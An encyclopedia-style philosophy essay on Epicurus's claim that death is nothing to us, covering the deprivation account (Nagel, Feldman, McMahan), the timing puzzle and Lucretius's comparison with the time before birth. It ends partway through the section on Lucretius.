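# Epicurus's "Death Is Nothing to Us" Argument and the Harm of Death

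## What Epicurus argued, step by step

Epicurus (341–270 BC) was a Greek philosopher who taught that pleasure is the goal of life and that false beliefs, especially about the gods and death, keep people from happiness. His best-known saying is that death is nothing to us, by which he meant that death cannot be bad for the person who dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002, last revised July 2026) calls the opposite claim, that death is at least sometimes bad for the one who dies, the harm thesis. Both sides agree that a death can be terrible for family and friends. They also mostly set aside life after death, since someone who expects to go on existing has different hopes and fears.

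Epicurus had a practical motive. Mitsis explains in *Epicurus on Death and the Duration of Life* that Epicurus thought the fear of death drives people to compete for power, prestige and money to try to hold death off, and that the competition only keeps them anxious. The doctrine about death is the second part of the "fourfold remedy", the summary of ethics used by Epicurus's school, and is the subject of Bjarnason's *Epicurus' Second Remedy* (2003).

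Epicurus based the doctrine on his view that a person is a union of body and soul, both made of atoms, and that the soul's atoms scatter at death. *Epicureanism and Death* (Glannon, 1993) cites Epicurus's *Letter to Herodotus* for the claim that the soul no longer has sensation once it has dispersed. So death ends both sensation and the person.

### Two arguments in the letter

The main text is the Letter to Menoeceus, a short guide to the good life that Epicurus wrote for a follower. It survives because the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius copied it into his *Vitae philosophorum*. In section 124 of R. D. Hicks's 1925 translation, Epicurus says that death is nothing to us because "good and evil imply sentience, and death is the privation of all sentience". He gives another reason in section 125: as long as we exist, death has not yet arrived, and "when death is come, we are not".

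These are different arguments, although readers often treat them as one. The first is that whatever is good or bad for people depends on what they feel, and the dead feel nothing. The second, which doesn't rely on any claim about feeling, is that a misfortune has to happen to somebody, and once a person has died there is nobody left for it to happen to.

A critic can reject either argument and still face the other. Someone who thinks a secret betrayal is bad for a person who never learns of it has a reason to resist the first argument, but that view doesn't count against the second. Some philosophers, including Fred Feldman according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that a person goes on existing for a while as a corpse. For them "we are not" is false, at least at first, but the first argument still stands because a corpse feels nothing. Frugé, in *Epicureanism and Skepticism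 about Practical Reason* (2019), finds another argument in the sentence from section 125: what is bad for someone must be bad at some time, and there seems to be no time at which death is bad for the person who dies.

The word "death" can refer to three things. Rosenbaum (1986), in *How to Be Dead and Not Care*, distinguishes dying, the process that leads to the end of a life, from being dead, the condition that follows, and from the moment between the two, which may have no duration. He takes Epicurus to be talking about being dead, and this is surely right. Dying happens to a living person and may hurt a great deal, and Epicurus had no reason to deny it. Hardly anyone would worry about a moment lasting a fraction of a second, however unpleasant, but people do dread the nonexistence afterwards.

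Jeff McMahan named the principles behind these arguments in *Death and the Value of Life* (1988). The second argument relies on the *existence requirement*, which holds that a person can suffer a misfortune only if the person exists when it occurs. The first is close to an *experience requirement*, which has a narrow and a wide form. In the narrow form, something can be bad for a person only if the person experiences it as bad. In the wide form, it can be bad only if it affects the person's experience in some way. Only the narrow form rules out the harm of death, since nobody experiences being dead, but death greatly affects experience by ending it.

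McMahan uses a story to distinguish the existence requirement from the narrow experience requirement. A man is on holiday on a remote island when his life's work collapses back home on Friday. A shark kills him on Sunday, before the news can reach him. Under the narrow experience requirement, the collapse was no misfortune for him, since he never knew of it. Under the existence requirement, it could still have been a terrible one, because he was alive when it happened. Examples of unknown misfortune therefore count against the narrow experience requirement but not against the existence requirement.

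### The argument in numbered steps

Three more terms are necessary before the first argument can go into strict form. Something is *intrinsically* bad for a person if it is bad in itself, as pain is. It is *extrinsically* bad if it is bad because of what it brings about or prevents: to see a stranger fall and break an arm is not bad in itself, but it may cause painful sadness. *Hedonism* is the view that only pleasure is intrinsically good for a person and only pain intrinsically bad. With these in hand, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument in nine steps, which come to this:

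1. Only pleasant experiences are intrinsically good for a person, and only painful ones are intrinsically bad (hedonism).
2. So nothing except an experience is intrinsically good or bad for anyone.
3. A person's death is not an experience.
4. So death is neither intrinsically good nor intrinsically bad for the person who dies.
5. A thing is extrinsically good or bad for a person only if it makes the person have something intrinsically good or bad.
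6. Death does not make the person who dies have any experiences.
7. So death is neither extrinsically good nor extrinsically bad for that person.
8. Whatever is good or bad for a person is so either intrinsically or extrinsically.
9. So death is neither good nor bad for the person who dies.

Steps 1 and 6 have a clear basis in the letter. Step 3 is safer than it may look, because it does not depend on whether people are aware of their deaths. A person can experience something that is not itself an experience, such as a cup on the table. Step 6 holds for being dead but not for dying, which can cause a lot of pain. On these premises, dying is bad only to the extent that it hurts, so dying in deep sleep is not bad for the person who dies.

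Step 5 does not appear in the letter, but the conclusion depends on it. The encyclopedia calls it extrinsic instrumentalism and attributes it to Epicurus with some caution. Voorhoeve (2018), in *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death*, sets out a charge that Feldman pressed in 1991. The charge concerns the inference from hedonism, and the claim that pleasures and pains cease at death, to the conclusion that death is not bad for the person who dies. Without step 5, this inference is invalid, because the two premises show only that death is not bad *in itself* (step 4). A hedonist can accept that and still hold that death is bad because it prevents further pleasure. Broome (2008), in *What is your life worth?*, goes further and says hedonism implies that death normally does harm. Cicero made much the same complaint in antiquity.

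Feldman's charge is fair if we read the sentence in section 124 alone. Step 5 makes the argument valid, and the dispute is then over whether step 5 is true. The reply that death harms by deprivation is largely a denial of step 5, on the ground that something can also be bad because of what it prevents.

Epicurus may have taken step 5 for granted because of how he thought about choice and pleasure. In the letter he advises people to pass up pleasures that lead to greater annoyance and to put up with pains that lead to greater pleasure, so he measures things by the feelings they bring. He also, unusually, equates pleasure with the absence of pain in the body and of trouble in the soul. On this view, a waking person who isn't feeling pleasure must be in pain or distress, so whatever prevents pleasure also produces something bad. Death is the main exception, and dreamless sleep is a minor one.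 A philosopher who thought about pleasure in this way could easily hold step 5 without seeing that it needed a defence.

Voorhoeve repairs the argument differently. He rejects step 5 and grants that death is bad for people whose lives would have been better had they continued. But he argues that an Epicurean sage who has reached the most pleasant state has a complete life, which more time in that state would not improve. This argument is also valid, but it offers comfort only to people who have reached that state, so its conclusion is narrower than Epicurus's claim to Menoeceus that death is nothing to *us*.

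The argument from section 125 has a gap of the same kind. Frugé distinguishes two readings of the existence requirement. On the weak reading, a state of affairs can be *intrinsically* good or bad for a person only if the person exists when it obtains. Almost everyone accepts this, and it allows that death could be extrinsically bad. The strong reading extends the condition to extrinsic goods and evils. Epicurus needs the strong reading, but the observation that the dead do not exist does not establish it.

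### Rosenbaum's version

Rosenbaum tried to strengthen the argument by basing it on three premises. First, a state of affairs is bad for a person only if that person can experience it at some time. Second, a person can experience a state of affairs only if it begins before the person's death. Third, a person's being dead does not begin before the person's death. It follows that nobody can experience being dead, and therefore that being dead is not bad for anyone who is dead.

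The third premise is true by definition. For the second, Rosenbaum argues that a person can experience something only if it can affect them, and that effects come after their causes. A state that begins only once the person is gone therefore cannot affect them. He supports the first premise with examples. A dreadful performance of a Mozart symphony is not bad for someone who has never been able to hear, provided that it could harm them only through its sound. The stench of a cigar is not bad for someone born without a sense of smell. He thinks the best explanation is that what a person cannot experience cannot be bad for that person, and the dead cannot experience anything.

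Thomas Nagel, whose 1970 essay "Death" reopened the modern debate, had pointed to evils that their victims never notice, such as betrayal by friends or the ruin of a reputation through rumours the person never hears. These cases are a serious problem for a version that requires actual, conscious experience, but the word "can" lets Rosenbaum accept them all. Someone who never discovered a betrayal could have discovered it, and may have been affected by it without being aware of it, as people are by low-level radiation. Rosenbaum's first premise also covers every kind of badness, intrinsic and extrinsic, so he doesn't need a separate step 5.

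One difficulty is that Rosenbaum does not settle how far we may depart from the actual circumstances when judging what someone "can" experience. The man on McMahan's island lived for two days after his work collapsed, but no news could have reached him in that time, so it is unclear whether he "could" have experienced the collapse. A greater difficulty is that Rosenbaum's examples all concern things that would do harm through their sound or smell.

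A bad performance does not harm a deaf person, but deafness itself may, because it prevents them from hearing music. Being dead is more like being deaf than like the bad performance. Deaf people live with their deafness and can feel its effects, so the case does not contradict Rosenbaum's premise. But it suggests that his examples give little support to the premise where he most needs it, for things that might be bad because of what they prevent.

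### From harmlessness to fearlessness

Epicurus needed one more step to free people from fear. In the letter, he calls a man foolish for saying that he fears death because the prospect is painful, even though death itself will not be. He replies that if something will not trouble us once it arrives, the distress we feel while expecting it is "groundless". As Glannon states the principle, if something is not bad when it is present, nobody has rational grounds to fear it beforehand.

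Epicurus does not deny that the fear of being dead is painful. Rosenbaum compares it with the fear of dental treatment. A patient who dreads a root canal has two bad experiences, the dread and the procedure, while a person who dreads being dead has only the dread, which has no basis.

The principle is too simple as a general rule. An infection may cause no discomfort for weeks and then make a person very ill, so it is sensible to fear catching it. An Epicurean can amend the principle to cover later effects as well as present ones. Being dead has no later effects on the dead, so the amendment does not weaken the argument about death.

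The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder test case, in which sedation causes a person to miss a joyous occasion. Suppose that the sedation is not unpleasant and that the person never learns of the loss, so it causes no pain afterwards either. Anyone who knew of it in advance would still have a reason to object. If that is right, the principle fails for things that are bad because of what they prevent, and the step to fearlessness is no more secure than step 5.

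The Epicurean might answer that a reason to object is not a reason to be afraid. Fear seems appropriate when something would be awful to undergo, and neither sedation nor being dead is awful to undergo. This is a good answer, but it leaves people free to want more life and to be sorry that they will not get it, whereas Epicurus promised to take away "the yearning after immortality" as well as the fear.

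### The costs of the conclusion

McMahan observes that Epicurus's conclusion conflicts with beliefs that few people want to give up, such as that killing is wrong and that suicide can be rational or irrational. Suppose a murderer kills a sleeping man without waking him. The killing may devastate the man's family and violate his rights. But if Epicurus is right, ending the man's life does him no harm, so the most obvious explanation of why murder is so grave fails. By the same reasoning, a lifeguard who pulls an unconscious swimmer from the sea may spare the swimmer's children grief, but does not save the swimmer from any harm in being dead.

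Step 9 also implies that death is never *good* for the person who dies. The letter mentions people who choose death as a respite from the evils in life, but according to the argument, death cannot benefit even someone in incurable agony. The textbook chapter *Don't Fear the Reaper* adds, for religious readers, that a Creator who tried to punish sinners by ending their consciousness forever would not be punishing them.

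Rosenbaum would not count such results as a refutation. Epicurus set out to correct common sense, which he thought a source of misery, so we should expect his conclusions to clash with it. Frugé raises an objection that is harder to dismiss in this way. He argues that to deny that a longer life could have been better for the person who died, an Epicurean has to hold that merely possible states of affairs are neither good nor bad for that person. But people who deliberate about their own good compare possible futures, most of which never come about. On this view, their reasoning would be radically mistaken even in matters that have little to do with death.

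McMahan suggests that an Epicurean could fall back on the view that continuing to live can be good for a person even though death is not bad for that person. Death would then be bad because it excludes something that would have been good for someone, though it is bad for nobody. This restores a reason not to kill and a reason to rescue. McMahan thinks it also makes the fear of death reasonable again, so an Epicurean who accepts this view can still say that death is not bad for the person who dies, but loses the comfort that Epicurus wanted from the doctrine.

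## The reply that death harms by deprivation

The most common reply to Epicurus, called the *deprivation account*, is that death harms people by taking away life they would otherwise have had. In its usual form, the account holds that death is bad for a person to the extent that it makes their whole life less good than it would otherwise have been.

Most modern versions of this reply start from Nagel's 1970 essay, in which Nagel agrees with Epicurus that there is nothing bad about the condition of being dead. If death is an evil, he argues, the evil is the loss of life. Bach had more of the good of being alive than Schubert because he lived longer, but nobody thinks that Shakespeare, who has been dead three centuries longer than Proust, has suffered more from death. Most people also would not object to three hundred years in suspended animation if they woke up afterwards and lived out the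 rest of their years.

Nagel uses the same point against the popular explanation that people dread death because they have tried to imagine what being dead is like. Total unconsciousness is just as impossible to imagine from the inside, yet people who are averse to death don't usually mind being unconscious for a while, as long as they don't lose much waking life.

### Harms that nobody feels

If the narrow experience requirement were true, a loss that nobody feels could not be a harm. One of Nagel's two main cases against it is a man whose friends betray him without his ever finding out. Nagel thinks the betrayal is still a misfortune for the man. If betrayal were bad only because discovering it hurts, it would be hard to explain why discovering it hurts. The natural explanation is that the victim learns of something bad that has already happened to him.

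As McMahan observes, cases of this kind count against both the wide and the narrow experience requirements. The deprivation account conflicts only with the narrow one, so it needs only that one to be false. The betrayal is also an imperfect parallel to death, because it is a bad thing that happens to the man rather than the absence of a good one. Someone could accept that the betrayal harms him and still doubt that a mere absence can harm anyone.

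The other case is closer to death. A brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies his few remaining desires, and he is free from care. Most people would call this a severe misfortune, above all for the man himself. Yet he does not mind it, and nobody pitied him when he was in much the same condition at three months old. Nagel argues that the misfortune consists in the contrast between the man as he is and the person he was and could be now.

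The injured man's harm consists entirely of missing goods, since he feels no pain and is unaware of his loss. His case is especially awkward for Epicurus, who thought that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain and distress are gone. The injured man seems to have reached that limit. An Epicurean could reply that his contentment is worth less than a sage's, borrowing Voorhoeve's suggestion that pleasures are worth more when they result from good reasoning and control over one's life.

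The case does not refute Epicurus's second argument, however. If the injured man still exists, a defender of the existence requirement can agree that he is badly off but deny that the dead are. If he no longer exists, which Nagel thinks is a real possibility, the same defender will treat the injury as a death and reply that someone who does not exist cannot be badly off. Nagel holds that a misfortune need not coincide in time with its victim, but this leaves unclear when the loss occurs.

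### Feldman's formula

Fred Feldman gave the account a precise form in "Some Puzzles About the Evil of Death" (1991). He used *possible worlds*, which are complete descriptions of ways things might have been, and called one world "nearest" when it is the most similar to the actual one. Bergström (2014), in *Döden som förlust* ("Death as Loss"), explains the formula. Let V(s, w) be everything that is good for a person s in a world w, minus everything that is bad for s in w. Let w be the nearest world in which s dies at a given time, and w′ the nearest world in which s does not die then. The death is bad for s if and only if

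V(s, w) < V(s, w′).

For someone who has died, the deprivation account compares the life the person had with the life they would otherwise have had. Feldman later gave a numerical example, which Draper (1999) quotes in *Disappointment, Sadness, and Death*. Feldman imagines that he dies in an air accident on the way to Europe. If the life that ends there is worth +500 to him, and a life that includes his retirement is worth +1,100, his death has a value of −600.

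A hedonist can accept all of this, because hedonism only determines what goes into V, and a painless death can lower the total without adding any pain. Ekendahl (2012) and Broome both conclude that most deaths are bad for the person who dies. People who think other things matter too, such as the fulfilment of desires, can add them to V. Feldman assumed hedonism only for the sake of the argument.

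The hedonist has to give up step 5 of the Epicurean argument, which counts what a thing brings about but not what it prevents. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this step easy to give up. Sedation before surgery is good for the patient because it prevents great suffering, whether or not it leads to any pleasure later. If a thing can be good because it prevents pain, it is hard to see why a thing can't be bad because it prevents pleasure.

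The encyclopedia illustrates the comparison with Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. Had she lived, she would have prospered for 25 years and then suffered for five. The following figures are invented. Count each good year as +10 and each bad one as −4. The years she loses are then worth

(25 × 10) + (5 × −4) = 250 − 20 = 230.

Her first 25 years are the same in both lives, so they cancel out, and her death deprives her of 230. If the next 25 years would instead have been bad, at −6 each, and the last five fairly good, at +4 each, the total is −150 + 20 = −130. Death is then good for her, although she misses five years that she would have enjoyed. The deprivation account can therefore explain why death is sometimes a benefit, a possibility that Epicurus's argument rules out.

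### What would have happened otherwise?

The calculation depends on what we compare the death with. Nagel sometimes writes as if the alternative were life without end. People can imagine going on indefinitely, he says, so death is always "an abrupt cancellation of indefinitely extensive possible goods". McMahan objects that we can imagine a future of endless misery just as easily, so imaginable futures do not show whether a death is good or bad. He thinks we should ask what would in fact have happened if the person had not died then, which for most people is some more years and then death from another cause. This comparison also makes it easier to explain why dying at thirty is usually worse than dying at eighty, which would be puzzling if everyone's loss were infinite.

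The phrase "if he had not died" can mean several things. McMahan describes a bus accident that kills two men. Schmoe has just turned thirty and is in robust health. Joe is six months younger, but his autopsy reveals a symptomless disease that would have killed him within two months. The accident seems to have deprived Schmoe of decades of life and Joe of at most two months. That fits the judgement that a bystander who knew about the disease and could save only one of them should save Schmoe. But Joe's mother is unlikely to find the autopsy consoling. If Joe had died of the disease two months later, everyone would have called it a tragedy, and she may well ask how an even earlier death can be less bad.

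McMahan's other case is a young officer in the charge of the Light Brigade, a disastrous British cavalry attack in the Crimean War. A soldier named Ivan shoots and kills him. If Ivan had missed, a second soldier, Boris, would have killed the officer within seconds. In the world most like ours in which Ivan's bullet doesn't kill him, the officer lives only a few seconds longer. If we compare his actual life with his life in that world, his death was hardly a misfortune, which is hard to believe.

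McMahan distinguishes the two cases because Ivan and Boris belong to the same causal sequence, while the bus and the disease do not. He proposes that we imagine away the whole chain of causes behind a death, which he calls its *transitive cause*, and keep the laws of nature fixed. We then ask how the person fares in the world that is otherwise most like ours up to the time of the death. Without the chain that led to Ivan's shot, there is no Crimean War, so Boris is no threat either, and the officer presumably lives a long life. Without the chain that led to the bus accident, Joe still dies of his disease. On McMahan's account, Joe's mother is right to grieve, but not over the accident alone, because the accident and the disease together explain why Joe has lost his future.

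This gives the right results for the cases McMahan built it around, but it is doubtful as a general solution. It must distinguish the causes of a death from the mere conditions for it, so that the war counts as a cause but Ivan's birth and the oxygen he breathed do not. McMahan says he has no analysis of this distinction. Without one, it is unclear why the causal chain would not extend back through the causes of the war to events before the officer's birth, without which he might never have existed.

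McMahan raises a similar difficulty himself. A young woman he calls Genette dies of an incurable genetic condition. Anyone born without the condition would have been a different person, so Genette could not have existed without the cause of her death. McMahan outlines three responses without choosing between them. We could accept that her death was no misfortune, compare her with a very similar person who lacks the condition, or imagine that something suppressed its effects even though the laws of nature rule that out.

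Feldman treated the officer differently. The same death can be described in many ways, such as "he dies from Ivan's bullet" and "he dies young", and the nearest world in which it does not happen depends on the description. Feldman chose "he dies young". Bergström replies that in the nearest world where the officer does not die young, he dies as soon as he stops being young, perhaps at thirty. Bergström makes the same objection to the air accident, because the world most like ours is probably one in which Feldman takes a slightly earlier or later flight and dies on that one. Taken literally, the formula makes almost every death trivial, which Bergström notes agrees well with Epicurus.

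Bergström is right about what the formula literally implies, but that is a reason to give up a strict reading of "nearest" rather than to conclude that Schmoe lost nothing. If the bus had missed him, he would probably have lived for decades, as healthy men of thirty usually do. There may also be no single correct comparison. McMahan considers a man dying of cancer whose doctors can prevent a haemorrhage. The doctors need to know whether a few more days in his condition would be good for him, while people who mourn him will compare his death with a life free from cancer. McMahan also wants one overall verdict, but Epicurus's opponents don't need one. Epicurus claimed that death is never bad for the person who dies, so one clear case like Schmoe's refutes him, provided that losses of this kind count as harms.

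### Do merely possible goods count?

An Epicurean can deny that merely possible pleasures count. The years that Hilda would have had never come about, so on this view they contain nothing for her to lose. Frugé objected that this leads to scepticism about practical reason. For example, someone who takes the duller of two jobs misses pleasures that were merely possible. If these count for nothing, the choice was no worse for that person than the alternative.

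Epicurus's own advice to pass up pleasures that lead to greater annoyance faces the same problem. People who follow the advice never suffer the annoyance, so they benefit by avoiding a merely possible pain.

A more cautious Epicurean might count possible goods only where the person will still exist to go without them. This view can still account for the choice between jobs, but it also implies that a patient has no self-interested reason to take a drug that would prevent a painless death and give her thirty happy years. An Epicurean might accept this, but would need an independent argument for the restriction, and it is hard to find one that does not already assume death is harmless. McMahan's diagnosis of the existence requirement seems to apply here too. In most cases a person has to exist to suffer a misfortune, and Epicureans extend this rule to death, the one case where it is in dispute.

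### Lacks that do no harm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a better objection. Most people would have better lives if they were geniuses, but it seems odd to say that not being a genius harms them. If people can miss out on so much good without being harmed, perhaps death can also deprive them of good without harming them.

Draper thinks this gap in the deprivation account is real. He would be enormously better off if he found Aladdin's lamp, so by Feldman's formula his failure to find it today has enormous disvalue for him. But this failure is not a misfortune, and being upset about it would be silly. Feldman was therefore too quick to conclude from a value of −600 that his death would be a terrible misfortune. Draper distinguishes what is merely *comparatively bad*, meaning that the alternative would have been better, from a *genuine evil*, which merits distress or another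 negative emotion. This is the right distinction to press against the deprivation account, because an Epicurean could grant that death is comparatively bad and still tell people not to be troubled by it.

Draper then argues that many deaths are genuine evils. He compares the lamp with a trip to Barcelona with his dearest friends, which he misses because of unexpected jury duty. The trip is worth far less than the lamp, but missing it is a misfortune and disappointment is appropriate. He suggests that the trip differs from the lamp because it was highly likely and he reasonably hoped for it. When something prevents a person from receiving a large benefit that they hoped for and were very likely to get, this is normally a misfortune and merits severe disappointment. Most travellers who board a plane can expect to survive the flight, so Feldman's death in the air counts as such a misfortune.

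The principle is weaker for other deaths, because an early death might be likely in a world full of plague, and many very old people are unlikely to live much longer. Draper does not claim that his condition is necessary, and he offers further grounds for distress. A good human life may need a certain length, so it is reasonable to want that much even where few people get it. Death also separates a person from people and places they are attached to, and Draper thinks sadness is a fitting response to such a loss even when it is unavoidable. He would dread seeing a dear friend for the last time even if a spell would then make him forget her and someone else would immediately take her place in his affections.

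Death differs from a lack of genius partly because it takes away things people already have and love. Draper's response therefore meets the objection for most premature deaths and many late ones. An Epicurean could still resist it, because it relies on hopes and attachments that Epicurus thought people could learn to do without.

### A life that is already complete

Voorhoeve takes up this possibility. He argues that a sage's life is already complete, so more time adds nothing to it even on the deprivation account. He draws on Epicurus's claim that longer pleasure is not greater pleasure. In the *Key Doctrines*, a collection of his sayings, Epicurus holds that the body would need infinite time to satisfy its demand for pleasure, but that reason "brings about the complete life, so that we no longer need infinite time". An obvious objection is that a limit on how pleasant a life can be at any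 moment does not limit how much pleasure it contains. Even if Hilda's years cannot go above +10, twenty-five of them add up to more than one. Voorhoeve agrees that Epicurus cannot have measured lives by adding up pleasure in this way. He looks instead to the sage's desires to explain why more time adds nothing.

A sage's desires about the future are mostly *conditional*. The sage wants to be tranquil tomorrow if still alive, but does not want to stay alive in order to be tranquil. Other desires concern things that no longer depend on the sage's survival, as when Epicurus arranged in his will for his school to keep its land. Death cannot thwart either kind of desire. Voorhoeve adds the premise that, for a reasonable and well-informed adult, something is bad only if it thwarts one of that person's desires. On these assumptions, V is the same whether the sage dies now or after ten more tranquil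 years, so Feldman's own formula implies that the sage loses nothing by dying now.

Death can still be bad for Epicureans who die before they reach tranquillity. Voorhoeve cites Philodemus, a later Epicurean, who thought some young people die miserably for this reason. There must have been many of them, since Voorhoeve cites estimates that fewer than half of people in the ancient world lived to twenty.

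The premise about desires is the weak point. If it were true, people could make almost any loss harmless by ceasing to care about it in advance. Suppose a man knows he will suffer Nagel's brain injury and trains himself not to mind whether he keeps his intelligence. The injury still seems bad for him. Voorhoeve could answer that such a man is not reasonable, but he would then have to explain why it *is* reasonable not to want another year that the sage agrees would be enjoyable. His main explanation is that wanting it would put tranquillity at risk. That makes indifference to further life useful, but it does not show that further life would be worth nothing.

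Voorhoeve acknowledges that the sage's life requires people to keep away from those whose vulnerability would make them anxious, to avoid serious commitment to projects that may well fail, and to have no loved ones whose happiness substantially depends on having them around. Most parents of small children cannot meet the last condition, so death can be bad for them even on Voorhoeve's version of Epicureanism.

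## When death harms, and Lucretius's comparison with the time before birth

Suppose the deprivation account is right, and Hilda's death at 25 costs her thirty years that would have been good on the whole. It is still hard to say *when* she is worse off because of it. While she is alive she has not yet lost anything, and once she is dead nobody is left to be badly off. This is the *timing puzzle*. Cyr, in *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?*, gives a version of the argument that he takes from Jens Johansson:

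1. Anything that is bad for a person is bad for that person at some time.
2. A person's death is not bad for that person at any time, whether before, during or after it.
3. So death is not bad for the person who dies.

Many philosophers reject premise 2 and try to name a time. Others reject premise 1.

### Looking for a time

A painful death makes people worse off while they are dying, but most of the harm of death is not pain. Julian Lamont argued that people suffer this other harm at the moment of death. On his view, a loss occurs when an event ensures that a person will not get or keep a good that was otherwise available, and death is such an event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we don't think about other harms this way. Catching flu ensures several days of misery, but it makes people worse off during those days, not at the moment of infection, when they still feel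 well.

The flu example suggests that the harm comes later, as Neil Feit and Ben Bradley hold. Luper (2007), in *Mortal Harm*, rejects their view but gives a good example in its favour. Your enemy orders an accomplice to drug you, and you spend the next month unconscious. The order seems to harm you during that month, when you would otherwise have been going about your life. Bradley argues that death, likewise, is bad for people at exactly those times when they would have been living well. On this view, Hilda is worse off from 25 to 50 and presumably better off for the next five years, when she would have been suffering.

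Luper thinks that someone who no longer exists can still be worse off, or have other properties, at a given time. Philosophy classes still discuss Socrates, which isn't mysterious because only the people in the class have to change. Similarly, it can be true that Socrates lacked various pleasures in the years after his death.

Luper objects that lacking something is not the same as being badly off. A shoe, for example, has no friends but is not worse off for lacking them. He argues that a thing can be harmed at a time only if its well-being could rise or fall at that time, and that the well-being of the dead cannot. Bradley's account requires the dead to have a well-being level of zero, which can then be compared with the positive level they would have had. Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, reports that Bradley defends this by arguing that living people are at zero when nothing is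 good or bad for them, and that people who don't exist also meet this condition.

Bramble replies with the case of Rip, who has a very happy childhood and a very happy adulthood separated by a very long period of unconsciousness. If, to use invented figures, Rip spent 40 years at +10 and 160 unconscious years at zero, his average well-being would be only 2. Bramble thinks Rip's average is very high, and concludes that the unconscious years have no level of well-being, just as a radio turned all the way down produces no sound rather than a sound of zero volume.

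This argument rules out too much, including the clearest case of a deprivation with a date. If unconscious people have no level of well-being, your enemy's order does not make you worse off during the lost month either. Luper's objection avoids this result, since a drugged person presumably still has the capacity for pleasure and pain. Bradley could stipulate that the dead have a well-being level of zero, and the totals would be correct. Adding up Hilda's missing years one at a time gives 230, the same loss as before. But we also get 230 if we leave those years out of her actual life, so the arithmetic does not show that she had any level of well-being while dead.

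The remaining possibility is that death makes people worse off while they are still alive. George Pitcher suggested in 1984 that a death several months away can thwart a desire someone has now. Luper develops the idea with the example of a man who makes some project the centre of his life and dies before he can finish it. While he is working on it, he wants something that will not happen, and Luper thinks his life is going less well than it would if the project were going to succeed. His death makes it true, even while he is alive, that the project will fail, but it does not cause any change in the past.

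Luper adds that future events can affect present interests in ordinary life too. He imagines cutting off a vengeful driver, who next month will persuade Luper's fiancée that Luper is a notorious criminal. She will still marry him, but will secretly loathe him. Luper thinks this is already bad for him, though he doesn't know about it.

Bramble has two objections. He borrows one from David Velleman, who observed that when a person's youthful hopes come true later, we don't say that their hard youth was not so bad after all. The other is about Luna, who would have discovered poetry and loved it for years if she had not died. Her death deprives her of this, although it thwarts no desire she ever had.

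Luper could answer that people have an interest, throughout their lives, in those lives going as well as possible. That answer covers Luna's case, but it also implies that Hilda was worse off on a happy afternoon when she was ten, because she was going to die at 25. This is much harder to believe than Luper's claim about the man and his project.

### The man on the island

McMahan's story of the holiday island also tests the existence requirement, the principle that a person can suffer a misfortune only while they exist. Suppose the man's life's work collapses just after the shark kills him, instead of two days before. He is unaware of the collapse either way, but under the existence requirement only the earlier one can be a misfortune for him. McMahan finds it hard to believe that such a small difference in timing could matter so much, and takes this as a reason to reject the requirement.

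The case will not persuade a hedonist, who can treat the two collapses alike by saying that neither is bad for the man because neither affects how he feels. Someone who agrees with Pitcher can also treat them alike, by saying that even the later collapse makes the man worse off while he is alive and hoping for success. This view is compatible with the existence requirement, because McMahan's principle does not require the person to exist when the *cause* of the misfortune occurs.

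McMahan thinks he doesn't need the example, because death itself is a clear counterexample to the requirement. People object to death because they will not exist when they might have been enjoying life, and he sees no reason to give up this objection to preserve the requirement. He admits that his view may have an unwelcome implication. If people can suffer misfortunes after they have ceased to exist, it may be bad for a writer that critics unjustly despise her work after her death, and good for a neglected artist to become famous after death. Hedonists can avoid this result, because death deprives people of experiences, while nothing that happens afterwards can affect their experiences. Most other opponents of Epicurus have to accept posthumous harms and benefits, or explain why death is different.

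### Harm without a date

In 1991, Feldman answered the timing puzzle by saying that death is bad for its victim "eternally". Luper shows that Feldman meant it is always true that Lincoln's assassination was bad for him, not that Lincoln has been suffering from it since before he was born. Similarly, if I stubbed my toe yesterday, it is always true that this was bad for me, but I was worse off only while the toe hurt. Feldman's claim is that one possible life is worth less to Lincoln than another, and that comparison is true at all times, just as 6 is always less than 7.

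Feldman is right about this, but his answer leaves open when Lincoln was worse off. Nagel thought it was a mistake to expect an answer. The dead man had a definite place in time, but Nagel says his misfortune need not have one. It is simply that "his life is over and there will never be any more of it". William Grey took Nagel to mean that the harm has blurred boundaries, like the onset of baldness. This does not help much, because even a blurred period has to fall before, during or after death.

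A better way to develop Nagel's thought is to reject premise 1. On this view, which Johansson calls *atemporalism*, death can be bad for people without being bad for them at any time. Bramble defends it by distinguishing a person's well-being at a given moment from the value of the person's life as a whole. Death can lower the value of the whole life without lowering the person's well-being at any moment. Similarly, an unfinished symphony may be worse for lacking a finale even though none of its existing bars is any worse.

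Bradley worries that atemporalism makes death a different kind of evil from illness and injury, which are bad because they make people worse off at particular times. We might then be unable to say whether a given death was worse than a given injury. Bramble answers that we should judge illness and injury by their effect on the whole life too. A broken leg makes a person worse off for some weeks, but it is bad because it makes the person's life as a whole go less well.

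Bramble also argues that a short, mild headache makes no difference to the value of a life and so is not bad at all. This is hard to accept, but atemporalism does not depend on it. A hedonist who adds up pleasures and pains can say that every headache lowers the total slightly. Atemporalism is the most convincing answer to the timing puzzle because it doesn't require the dead to have a level of well-being or the living to be harmed by deaths that are decades away. Premise 1 is plausible for pains, which happen at particular times, but a shortfall in a whole life does not happen at a particular time.

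### What Lucretius wrote

Even if death needs no date to be bad, the deprivation account faces a problem about the time before birth that goes back to Lucretius, a Roman poet of the first century BC who put Epicurus's philosophy into verse in *On the Nature of Things*. Lucretius compares that time with death twice in book 3. In lines 832–842 he recalls the wars with Carthage, when the whole world shook and nobody knew which side would rule it. He says that we felt no distress then, and that after death nothing will be able to stir our senses, even if the earth mixes with the sea and the sea with the sky. In lines 972–977 he tells his readers to look back at the eternity before they were born, which was nothing to them. He calls it a mirror in which nature shows them the time after their death, and asks whether they see anything fearful in it.

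Modern philosophers often take this to be an argument about attitudes, that because nobody minds not having existed earlier, nobody should mind that they will not exist later. Warren (2001), in *Lucretius, Symmetry Arguments, and Fearing Death*, uses the tenses of the verbs to argue that Lucretius was making a simpler point, comparing our condition before birth with our condition after death. In the Carthage passage, Lucretius says that we *felt* no pain before birth and *will* feel none after death, and he says nothing about how we feel now. The mirror passage is less clear, because looking back happens in the present. But Lucretius writes *fuerit* there, which most naturally means that the earlier time "was" nothing to us, when he could have written *sit*, "is". Warren finds the same comparison in Cicero and Plutarch.

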